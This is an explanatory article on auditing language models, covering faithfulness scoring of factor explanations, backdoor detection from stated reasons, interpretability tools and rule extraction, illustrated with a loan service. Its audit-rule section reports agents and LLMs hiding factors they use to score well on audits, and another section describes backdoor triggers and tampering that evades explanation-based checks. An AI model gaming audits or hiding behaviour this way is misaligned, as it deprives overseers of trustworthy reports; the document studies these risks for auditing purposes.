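A sentence of reasons is hard to grade, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked for numbers instead. They tested three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 200 questions from each of four datasets. The model answered a question and rated each factor's importance from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered each factor, usually three times, and recorded the share of alterations that changed the answer. If *p*ⱼ is the reported importance of factor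 *j*, *D*ⱼ is the measured effect and *m* is the number of factors, the score is:

score = 1 − (1/*m*) × Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *D*ⱼ)²

A perfect report scores 1.

| Dataset | Factors | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | Numbers in the problem | 0.965 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several texts) | Ten paragraphs | 0.783 |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | Identity, behaviour, context, qualifications and the wording of the question | 0.709 |
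| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | Facts given as evidence | 0.458 |

These scores are weaker than they look. A model that rated every factor 0.5 would always score at least 0.75, because none of its errors could exceed 0.5. The averages for BBQ and StrategyQA are below 0.75, and the average for HotpotQA is barely above it.

Some of the low scores may be due to the test, which, like leave-one-out, works poorly when facts can replace each other. The results for StrategyQA also varied widely between models, from 0.306 for Qwen3.7-Max to 0.861 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

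In one accurate case, answering a question about the Memphis Hustle, a basketball team, required two of the ten paragraphs. Qwen3.6-Plus rated those two 1 and the other eight 0. The alterations gave the same result, so the ratings received a perfect score.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse on a BBQ question about two candidates for an engineering job. In the question, Helen did badly on the maths part of the interview and John did well. When asked who was good at maths, the model answered "John".

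| Factor | Reported importance | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (gender) | 0 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0 | 1 |
| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

The report scored 0.14. It rated gender as irrelevant, although altering gender changed the answer. The changed answer doesn't prove that the model favours men. The study's identity template swaps attributes between the two people, and if it exchanged the names, Helen became the one who did well, so an unbiased reader would change the answer too. To test for bias, an auditor would have to describe the same performance for both candidates.

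Another low score may have an even simpler cause, which is that Zhang and colleagues compared answers by exact wording. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied "Not provided in the text" to a question about book sales, and rated only one of ten paragraphs as important. Altering any of the ten changed the answer, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as mistaken introspection, but even a reply such as "not stated" would have counted as a change.

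### Which factors the auditor checks

The score also depends on how the auditor divides the input. Zhang and colleagues merged the five BBQ factors into three groups and then into two, without collecting any new answers. They gave each group the highest rating among its factors and counted it as having an effect if any of its factors did. The average score rose from 0.709 with five factors to 0.719 with three groups and 0.794 with two. In Helen and John's case, merging identity with behaviour would make the reported importance and the measured effect match perfectly at 1, and the zero for gender would no longer appear in the results.

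If an auditor saved queries by checking only the factors that the model rates as important, the audit would miss the zero for gender and favour a model that reports 0 for factors it uses. Suppose changing the postcode alters half of all decisions and the model correctly reports 0.5. The measured effect can't be exactly 0.5 with three trials, so the correct report always loses some points when the auditor checks it. A report of 0 would lose no points because the auditor wouldn't check it.

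Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that chose whichever report would score best. When factors reported as more important were more likely to be checked, the agent reported zero importance for 36.9% of factors that did have an effect. The remaining 63.1% appear to have had no effect, so zero was the truthful report for them, and the agent probably hid every factor that mattered. When the checks didn't depend on the report, it reported every factor truthfully. Spreading 10% of the checks evenly across all factors was enough to make about 98% of the reports truthful.

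Real language models made the same switch when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible report. They switched much less when they had only a description of the rules, so current services probably don't game audits in this way without prompting. The blind spot exists either way, so an auditor of the loan service should test the postcode even if every explanation rates it as irrelevant.

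### Reasons as a sign of tampering

An explanation can be useful to an auditor who doesn't assume it is faithful. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) studied language models that sort texts into categories and give a reason. An attacker who tampers with such a model's training data can create a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a hidden trigger appears in the text and then gives the category the attacker chose.

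Liu and Zou prompt the model for a category and a one-sentence summary of its reason, then measure how closely the words of the summary match the input. A backdoor often changes the category without producing a summary that fits the text, so an unusually poor match is a warning sign. The auditor needs some normal examples, 256 in the study, to learn what an ordinary match looks like, but doesn't need to know the trigger or see inside the model.

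The researchers tested two models with seven billion parameters, using four kinds of backdoor for each task. The table gives the range across the four. A missed text is one that contained the trigger, received the attacker's category and passed the check.

| Task | Missed, Qwen2.5 | Missed, Mistral | False alarms, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0–0.7% | 0–0.4% | 2.2–3.0% |
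| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0–0.6% | 0% | 1.7–3.2% |
| Types of question | 0% | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| Toxic comments | 1.3–1.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.5–3.7% |
| News topics | 1.2–50.3% | 1.0% | 2.2–3.7% |

The method worked well in every case except one. For news topics, it missed half of the texts with one kind of backdoor in Qwen2.5, but only 1% with the same kind in Mistral. An auditor would therefore have to validate the method on the model being audited.

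Detection became much weaker when the tampering also covered the explanations, and a second, more resource-intensive set of checks recovered only part of the loss. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". If the loan service gives a reason for approving an application that has little to do with the form, a person should review the case, but a reason that fits the form doesn't rule out tampering.

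## Methods that read a model's internals or trace its training data

A model's stated reason can be consistent with the loan form and still differ from what determined its answer. An auditor with white-box access can examine the model's calculations. Each layer produces an activation for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Several methods turn these lists into a form people can interpret, while others trace an output to training documents. If the lender rents its model, only the developer can run most of these methods.

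### Probes and the logit lens

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the input from an activation *h*:

probability = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. To test whether the loan model's activations encode a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up, an auditor would run several thousand forms through the model, save the activation at the last token of each, and fit *w* and *b* to predict the make-up. The auditor should measure the probe's accuracy on postcodes left out of the fitting, because the probe may have memorised the ones it was fitted on.

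If a probe is highly accurate, the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that this can happen even when the probe is perfectly accurate, and cites studies in which probes recovered information from randomised embeddings.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into token scores:

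score of token *y* = *h* · *W*_y

Here *W*_y is the list of weights for token *y* in that final step. The auditor sees the most likely token at each layer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a way to follow how a prediction develops from layer to layer. If "refuse" is already the most likely token before the loan model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may only justify a decision the model had already reached. But the lens reduces a long list of numbers to a single token, and early layers often give nonsense because their activations aren't yet in the form the final step needs.

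### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a concept that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list, which makes it attractive for discovery. Models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have entries, so the concepts overlap in the same numbers. The autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary:

encoder: *z* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*h* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc)

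decoder: *ĥ* = *b*_dec + Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

loss: ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Feature *j* has strength *z*ⱼ and direction *d*ⱼ, which is a list of numbers as long as *h*. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction of the activation, and the second penalises having many active features. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps only the *K* strongest features for each token.

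Researchers then collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common. The auditor sees a list of labelled features for each form. On the loan service, one feature might be "informal tone", which nobody had thought to test.

A readable label is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial activations from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. On real activations, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability,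 against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour.

Many features are also hard to label. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), more than nine in ten sampled features received no label, so the researchers couldn't use labels to compare autoencoders trained from different random starting points.

### Steering vectors

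Steering tests a direction by changing the activation and watching the output. A common way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. The investigator then adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

*v* = average *h* with the trait − average *h* without it

*h*′ = *h* + γ*v*

An auditor could compute *v* from pairs of loan forms that differ only in the neighbourhood, then add it to the model's activations on other forms. If the probability of refusal rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the direction affects the decision.

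A large γ can push activations far outside their normal range, where the model's behaviour is poor evidence about ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues mention an auditing method that works best when steering brings the model close to incoherence. The auditor should keep γ within the range that real forms produce and compare the results with those from random directions of the same length. Even then, the test shows only what effects the direction can have, and to learn its effect for one applicant, the auditor has to remove the amount that was present in the model's activations for that applicant.

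### Suppressing and scoring concepts in hospital notes

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, did this with sparse-autoencoder features. Their two models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, classify text rather than generate it. They read doctors' discharge notes and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. The data contain 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of them for patients who died. A model trained on such notes can learn to rely on templates, separators and other documentation quirks, which may predict deaths in one hospital's records but not in another's.

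The method has four steps:

1. Train autoencoders on activations from 200,000 notes, with 8,192 features, of which 64 are active for each token.
2. Have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, label each feature from the ten passages that activate it most. Repeat this three times. A feature counts as an artifact only if every run attributes it to formatting or to placeholders for removed names and dates, and no run links it to mortality.
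3. Subtract the artifacts from the activation of every token, and train the model's later layers on the result.
4. Score how much each feature contributes to each prediction.

The subtraction in step 3 is:

*h̃* = *h* − Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, summed over the artifact features

Anything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in the activation. This preserves useful medical information but can also leave traces of an artifact.

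For step 4, let *s* be the model's score for death before its conversion to a probability, and let *g*ₜ be the gradient of *s* with respect to the activation of token *t*. The contribution of feature *j* is:

*A*ⱼ = Σₜ *z*ₜⱼ × (*g*ₜ · *d*ⱼ)

Suppose a feature for palliative care has a strength of 2 on one token and 1 on another, and *g*ₜ · *d*ⱼ is 0.05 on the first and 0.03 on the second. The feature's contribution is 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.13, so removing it should lower the score for death by about 0.13. This is only an estimate because the gradient describes only small changes. Mu and Chen checked such estimates on 30 notes by removing about 180 features from each, one at a time. The estimated and measured effects ranked the features in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.976), but the sizes of the estimates were off by 38% on average. The estimates are good enough for deciding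 which features to examine. Computing them for all 7,568 test notes took about six minutes.

The table compares ordinary training with training after suppression, using TopK autoencoders. F1 balances missed deaths against false alarms, with 1 being a perfect score. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.

| Model and layer | F1, cutoff of 0.5 | F1, best cutoff | AUROC |
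|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.255 → 0.284 | 0.261 → 0.270 | 0.825 → 0.843 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.260 → 0.296 | 0.294 → 0.300 | 0.832 → 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.203 → 0.304 | 0.279 → 0.309 | 0.856 → 0.852 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.176 → 0.279 | 0.329 → 0.341 | 0.867 → 0.874 |

The large gains in the first column mostly disappear when each model uses the cutoff that worked best on separate validation data. Mu and Chen ran eight such comparisons, these four and four with another type of autoencoder, and found no statistically significant gain at the best cutoff. The predicted risks improved more reliably, becoming significantly more realistic in seven of the eight. In one case, Clinical-Longformer at layer 8, deleting the artifacts from the text before training worked equally well, with an F1 of 0.304.

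A further experiment blocked equal numbers of artifact features and mortality-related features in ClinicalBERT. Blocking the artifact features improved the predictions, and blocking the mortality-related features made them worse. The labels must therefore be right often enough to separate the two groups, though individual labels can still be wrong.

The main results label one feature "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of lung disease, and it adds 0.15 on average to the score for death. The appendix describes the same feature as worsening symptoms in general, and its sample passage lists a high temperature, "worsening pain" and drainage, which reads like standard advice on when to call a doctor. Another feature, which responds to a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, adds 0.21. A healthy finding should not predict death, so the model may still be relying on how doctors write notes. These implausible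 scores are useful because they can reveal this kind of problem. No clinicians checked the labels, and all the notes came from a single hospital.

### What a feature's label proves

Even a correct label doesn't show that a feature affects the model's output. In Mu and Chen's formula, a feature can be active with a strength of 5 and still contribute nothing if the output doesn't respond to its direction.

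*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured how often autoencoder features that match known true features have no causal effect. Among the matching features, 9% had no causal effect in an excellent autoencoder, and up to 77% had none in a degraded one. Some of these inert features matched the true direction almost perfectly. Other features were useless for detecting a concept but could still steer the output strongly, so a feature that does well at one task may do badly at the other.

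Before reporting that the loan model used a "deprived neighbourhood" feature, an auditor should test the label on new forms, including some that suggest poverty without naming a neighbourhood. The auditor should then subtract the feature from the model's activations on real applications and check whether this changes more decisions than subtracting random directions of the same size. If no decisions change, the neighbourhood may still matter, because another feature could carry the same information, a weakness this test shares with leave-one-out.

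An auditor can test a named factor, such as the postcode, more simply by changing it on the form than by examining the model's features, and doing so tests the whole service. Features are more useful for suggesting factors that nobody has named, which the auditor can then test on the form in the same way.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to map the steps between input and output. It usually relies on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a calculation instead of rewriting its result. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block and another block called an MLP. The transcoder receives the MLP's input *x* and learns to reproduce its output through a few active features. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the loss, where *x̂* is the transcoder's output:

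‖*x̂* − MLP(*x*)‖² + λ Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to build a map, called an attribution graph, for one prompt. Its points are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens. To compute the links, the investigator replaces the MLPs with transcoders and freezes the attention pattern, which makes the remaining calculation linear. The link from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is then:

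*A*(*s* → *t*) = *z*ₛ × (*d*ₛ · *J* · *e*ₜ)

Here *d*ₛ is the direction that *s* writes, *e*ₜ is the direction that *t* reads, and *J* describes how the frozen network carries *d*ₛ to *e*ₜ. The links into a feature add up exactly to its input. The investigator deletes negligible links, and experts group what remains into a circuit.

For a refused applicant, the graph might link the postcode to a "deprived area" feature, and that feature to "refuse". This would give the auditor a specific hypothesis about how the postcode affected the decision. However, the graph describes the replacement network, another surrogate, and only for that prompt. Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the postcode. The auditor would have to confirm the path by suppressing the "deprived area" feature in the original model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)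 acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce complex results that need interpretation.

Investigators can also attribute the output to parts of the network, such as neurons and attention heads, rather than to features. The direct method replaces a part's activation with its activation on a contrasting input, for example the same loan form with another postcode, and records the effect. This takes one run of the model for every part. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead learns a ranking of all the parts. At each training step, the method picks a random number *k*, mostly preserves the *k* highest-ranked parts, pushes the others towards their values on the contrasting input, and adjusts the ranking to keep the original answer. On a benchmark for finding circuits, it scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best method.

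The same approach can locate changes that training made to a model's weights. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, restoring 1% of the weights to their values before instruction training removed refusals while preserving the model's other abilities. A lender that had fine-tuned an open-weight model could use it to look for the changes behind an unwanted behaviour, without interpreting any features.

### Activation oracles

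An activation oracle answers questions about activations in words. Karvonen and colleagues make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The auditor saves activations from the original model and writes a prompt for the oracle with a placeholder token for each one, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The program adds each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

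*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after an activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an eight-billion-parameter model.

The oracles could recover information that was absent from the prompt. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. In another test, researchers trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle activations from prompts containing only a name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Both results are impressive for a method that needs only a question, but most answers were wrong and rarely indicated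 that they were guesses.

An oracle can also succeed without extracting any information beyond the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. If asked why the loan model refused someone, the oracle might recover "high debts" from the form and give a plausible reason, as an outsider who had read only the form would. The paper's remedy is to train the oracle on activations from the first part of a chain of thought and ask it about a later part.

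An oracle can also make the opposite error and miss a concept that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that a fine-tuned oracle can have such blind spots for particular concepts. A "no" from an oracle therefore doesn't rule out that the loan model uses the postcode.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites tests in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check, and finds that an oracle's stated confidence is unreliable. Asking it to choose between fixed options works better, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) offers a good template. The study tested whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", using activations from three depths of the network. It presented the options in both orders and compared the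 two answers' scores, so that a preference for the last option would cancel out.

In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one network describes an activation in words, and another checks the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train them without labelled explanations. A description that omits something important should make the reconstruction worse, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true.

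### Tracing an output to training documents

Training-data attribution aims to identify which documents led to an output. The most direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and measure the change in the output's loss, which is higher when the model assigns the output a lower probability. Retraining a large model for every document is impractical, so most methods estimate this change.

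Influence functions, which researchers adapted from statistics in 2017, use gradients. Let *g*_out be the gradient of the output's loss with respect to the model's weights, and *g*_doc the gradient of the document's loss. With *N* training documents, removing one should raise the output's loss by about:

(1 / *N*) × *g*_out · *H*⁻¹ · *g*_doc

If the two gradients point the same way, learning the document also made the output more probable. The Hessian matrix *H* corrects for the curvature of the training loss, since a step in one direction may change the loss much more than a step in another. For a model with eight billion weights, *H* would have 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods use rough approximations.

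Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, turn the question round. They ask how learning the output would affect the model's grasp of each document, on the hypothesis that influence in one direction mirrors influence in the other. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model:

1. Train one copy for ten steps to lower the loss on the output.
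2. Train the other for ten steps to raise it. In both copies, a correction limits changes to weights that matter for the rest of the training data.
3. Measure the loss of every training passage under both copies, and rank the passages by the size of the difference.

If a passage has a loss of 3.1 under the first copy and 3.6 under the second, its score is 0.5. The score is the absolute difference between the two losses, so we can't tell from it whether the passage made the output more or less likely.

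The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary books. In their main test, they trained each model for one more step on the ten highest-ranked passages and measured how much the output's probability changed.

| Method of ranking | Change, Wikipedia | Change, books |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 78% | 355% |
| BM25 (matching words) | 57% | 103% |
| GECKO (similar embeddings) | 30% | 216% |
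| TrackStar (influence estimates) | 9% | 56% |
| Random | 9% | 50% |

This test may favour DABGO, which itself picks passages by taking training steps, so the researchers also retrained the book model from scratch without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data. Removing DABGO's choices raised the output's loss more than removing the other methods' choices. Retraining provides the strongest kind of evidence available, but this experiment covered only four outputs and a model trained on two million tokens. Neighbouring passages also overlapped by half, so some of the removed text probably remained in the data.

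Other comparisons disagree about which methods work. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that plain word matching beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies of language models found that influence estimates correspond only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An auditor should choose the methods before seeing any results, and report the results from all of them.

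Few auditors will see the full training data of a commercial model. However, a lender that fine-tuned a model on its own past decisions has the fine-tuning data, and the dataset may be small enough for the lender to retrain the model without the suspect records. If refusals linked to postcodes then become rarer, the auditor has found a cause that the lender can remove.

### Language models interpretable by design

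All of these methods try to explain a network that was not trained to be readable. The company Guide Labs has tried to change the training instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes its model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model is a partial answer to Moshkovitz and colleagues' observation that no large language model is readable by design.

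Steerling has a concept module between the main network and the final step that scores tokens. The module splits each activation into three parts:

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + ε

The first part, *k̂*, is a weighted sum of directions for labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000. The second, *û*, does the same for unlabelled concepts that the model discovers in training, and ε is whatever remains. Because the final step is linear, the score of any token splits exactly:

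score of *y* = *k̂* · *W*_y + *û* · *W*_y + ε · *W*_y

For each token, the model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts. An auditor of a loan service built on it could directly read how much each concept added to the score of "refuse". These concepts are built into the model's calculation, unlike a sparse autoencoder's features.

Steerling also fills in masked text during training, so it has learned to treat a mask as a missing token. This makes a mask a natural baseline for removing a word from the form. The model can also retrieve training passages similar to its output, but according to the paper, this is a similarity search and doesn't identify what caused the output.

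The table gives average benchmark scores, on seven benchmarks before instruction training and a different set of six after it.

| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The instruction-trained version of Steerling, which is the version a lender would use, trails the three strongest models by 18 to 22 points, although Guide Labs calls the model competitive. Those models used more computation in training, so the gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone. In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computation. The module's effect on performance was small and did not grow with scale.

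The explanations are also incomplete, even though the formula is exact. After instruction training, concepts account for 89% of the size of the token scores, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. A language model rated how well the words favoured by labelled concepts fit their labels, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. A concept labelled "finance" might still carry information about neighbourhoods. The formula also covers only the last step. If a "credit risk" concept pushed the model towards refusal, the auditor can see how much it contributed, but the layers that activated it are as opaque as in any other language model.

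## Combining explanation methods

Shapley values can rank income, debt and postcode by how much they affect a loan service's decisions, but a ranking doesn't give a rule such as "refuse if income is low and the postcode is in the north". Rule learners produce such rules but can miss ones that depend on several factors at once. Some researchers have therefore combined the two, and others have used language models to describe attributions in words. A combination can be more useful than the separate methods but no more reliable, because the methods may share an error.

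### RuleFit: taking rules from trees

RuleFit gets its rules from decision trees. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, train many small trees on random parts of the data and turn every branch of every tree into a rule. Suppose a tree splits applicants by income, then splits the low earners by postcode. It gives four rules: "income is low", "income is high", "income is low and the postcode is in the north", and "income is low and the postcode is in the south". RuleFit then predicts the output from a weighted sum of all the rules:

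prediction = *a*₀ + Σₖ *a*ₖ*r*ₖ

Here *r*ₖ is 1 if rule *k* applies and 0 if it doesn't. RuleFit chooses the weights with LASSO, a regression that minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σₖ |*a*ₖ|. The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, which removes their rules from the model.

A tree with only two end points gives rules with one condition, so finding interactions takes larger trees. Even a large tree may miss an interaction, because it is built one split at a time. If the postcode matters only for applicants with low incomes and high debts, splitting on it may not appear to help until the tree has split on both income and debt, and the tree may stop growing before then.

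RuleFit also puts rare rules at a disadvantage. It ranks a rule by |*a*ₖ| × √(*s*(1 − *s*)), where *a*ₖ is the rule's coefficient and *s* is the share of cases to which the rule applies. The square root is 0.50 for a rule that covers half of all applicants and 0.20 for one that covers 4%. Friedman and Popescu penalise rare rules deliberately because little data supports them, but an auditor may be looking for one.

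### RuleSHAP: guiding the trees with Shapley values

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, tries to fix both problems with a method called RuleSHAP. The models under audit explained topics in climate action, health and gender equality, such as air pollution. Rule learners need numbers rather than text, so the method begins by scoring the topics and the answers:

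1. Ask the audited model to score each topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, such as how common, controversial or positive it is.
2. Score each answer. Separate programs measure its length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity. A language model grades it for slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification.
3. Calculate Shapley values for the topic scores. The weight of each score is the average size of its Shapley values plus their standard deviation, rescaled so that the weights add up to one.
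4. Train trees as in RuleFit, but offer each level of a tree only about one topic score, drawn at random in proportion to the weights.
5. Fit a LASSO that penalises rules less if they use scores with high weights.
6. Rank the remaining rules by the size of their coefficients, however few cases they cover.

Adding the standard deviation in step 3 gives more weight to effects that are large but rare. If a postcode adds 0.50 to the probability of refusal for only 4% of applicants, including the standard deviation raises its figure from 0.02 to about 0.12 before rescaling.

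Step 4 matters most for rules with two conditions. If a five-level tree draws at random from eleven equally weighted scores, it has a 12% chance of drawing both scores that a rule needs. If those two scores each have 30% of the total weight, the chance rises to 67%.

The LASSO in step 5 minimises:

½ Σᵢ (*v*ᵢ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼᵢ)² + α Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε)

Here *v*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *r*ⱼᵢ is 1 if rule *j* applies to its topic, and ρⱼ is the average weight of the scores in rule *j*. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose debt on a loan form has a weight of 0.5, income 0.4 and postcode 0.1. The penalty per unit of coefficient is then about 2.2α for a rule about debt and income, and 10α for a rule about postcode alone.

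RuleSHAP therefore depends heavily on its Shapley values. If they wrongly give the postcode a low weight, the trees rarely split on it, and the LASSO tends to discard the few rules that include it. RuleSHAP computes the Shapley values from answers already collected. When the calculation needs a topic with a new combination of scores, RuleSHAP uses the answer to the most similar topic in the collection. This saves queries, but the model is never queried again with just one property of a topic changed, so a property that usually accompanies a cause can be mistaken for the cause.

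### How well RuleSHAP recovered planted rules

Sovrano tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with between 4,179 and 10,544 topics per model. To plant a rule, the software added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic had certain scores. There were three sets of rules:

- One condition: explain very common topics at length and all others in a single sentence.
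- Two conditions: write several paragraphs about topics that are uncommon and at least moderately positive, and give the more positive ones a negative slant.
- Non-convex: keep the two-condition rules, but also use convoluted language if the topic's score for spanning several disciplines is 1, 3 or 5. No single range covers these values without including 2 and 4.

Each set affects several properties of the answers, which gives 14 trigger-output pairs per model, or 70 in all. The table shows the share of pairs whose top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one. The XGBoost program builds RuleSHAP's trees.

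| Method | One condition | Two conditions | Non-convex | All pairs | Rules extracted, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,755 |
| RuleFit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.314 | 8,857 |
| RuleFit with XGBoost | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.186 | 13,660 |
| RuleSHAP without the weighted LASSO | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.471 | 10,379 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.571 | 7,757 |

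Most of the gain comes from using Shapley values to choose which scores the trees can split on. Also weighting the LASSO adds 0.10 and removes a quarter of the rules. RuleSHAP did better than RuleFit overall on every model, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo it found only one of the three single-condition pairs, while RuleFit found two.

A rule can pick out the right cases without being an exact match, so Sovrano also measured how well each method's top rule identified the topics that triggered the planted behaviour. The median Matthews correlation was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. The two methods would therefore be about equally useful to an auditor who wants to know which applicants a service treats differently. RuleSHAP is better at stating the conditions correctly, which matters more when the auditor is comparing the service's rule with the lender's written policy.

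Much of RuleSHAP's advantage also comes from the outputs that a language model graded. On the 40 graded pairs, RuleSHAP found 18 rules and RuleFit found 5, while on the 30 pairs measured by separate programs, RuleSHAP found 22 and RuleFit found 17. The audited model did this grading, without the planted instructions. The same model also scored the topics and wrote the answers, so a quirk in how it responds could affect all three steps.

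The score of 0.40 for non-convex triggers is probably too high, because that group includes the two-condition rules carried over from the second set. On GPT-4o, for example, the top rule for answer length in this group was that uncommon, positive topics get longer answers. Its importance was 2,006, compared with 111 for the next rule, so an auditor would know where to stop reading. A real audit may not show such a clear gap, and RuleSHAP extracted between 943 and 2,316 rules per model.

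A more serious limitation is that the planted triggers used the same eleven scores that RuleSHAP takes as input, so RuleSHAP could always express at least the simpler rules. Like a fuzzy surrogate, it would miss any factor that its inputs don't measure. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the models without planted instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the main rules correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 97% of new topics on average. One such effect was that the model explained controversial topics in more difficult language. Sovrano then told the model to be objective on 173 topics for which a rule predicted subjective answers, and the average subjectivity of its answers fell from 0.53 to 0.15. This doesn't confirm the rule, since the same instruction would probably make answers on other topics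 more objective too. Sovrano calls the extracted rules "audit hypotheses" and recommends testing them with counterfactuals.

### Fuzzy rules with Shapley values

RuleSHAP's rules are crisp. Two other studies combine Shapley values with fuzzy rules, but they concern models of tabular data, not language models.

In *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification*, Noroozi, Sethunge and colleagues (2025) studied 1,094 flights into Doha. They labelled a flight "low" if less than 30% of the segments of its arrival path met the standard for a continuous descent. They trained classifiers on 29 features and used SHAP to pick the three most important: the descent rate, the number of segments and the average change in heading. They divided each into three fuzzy sets and extracted 14 rules. The rules were 90.5% accurate, compared with 90.8% for the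 best classifier using the same three features and 92.2% for the best using all 29.

Noroozi and colleagues note that the rules are consistent with the SHAP values. Some consistency is expected, because the researchers used SHAP to choose the features and drew the fuzzy sets using patterns in the SHAP values and expert knowledge. The rules come from the flights' actual labels rather than the classifier's predictions, so they describe the flights and are not a surrogate for the classifier.

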